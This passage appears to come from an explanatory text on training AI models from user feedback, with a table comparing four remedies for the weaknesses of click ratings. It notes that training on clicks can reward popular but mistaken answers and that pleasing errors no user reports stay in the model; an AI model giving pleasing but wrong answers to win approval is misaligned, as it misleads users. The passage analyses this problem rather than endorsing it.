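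Experts are expensive, and they don't know how much detail or warmth a particular user would have liked. Clicks still influence which faults the developer corrects, so a pleasing error that no user reports will stay in the model, though training won't reward it for being popular.

The table compares how each remedy affects the four weaknesses of clicks.

| Remedy | Little content | Selection | Random error | Systematic error |
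|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from follow-up messages | Large help: a message can identify and correct the fault | Some help: more users write than click, but satisfied users rarely do | Some help: unrelated messages have little effect | Little help unless the model weighs users' reasons |
| Asking after the outcome | No help if the user still gives one rating | Worse with real users, since many won't reply; simulation avoids this | Some help, but luck affects outcomes | Large help where harm is common and visible |
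| Recording acceptance or rejection | Some help: one bit covers a short suggestion | Large help: nearly every suggestion gets a label | Some help: errors average out over many suggestions | Helps only with faults the user can notice |
| Using clicks only to find faults | Large help: an expert explains the fault | Little help without a random sample | Large help: an expert rejects mistaken clicks | Stops training from rewarding popular errors, but can miss them |
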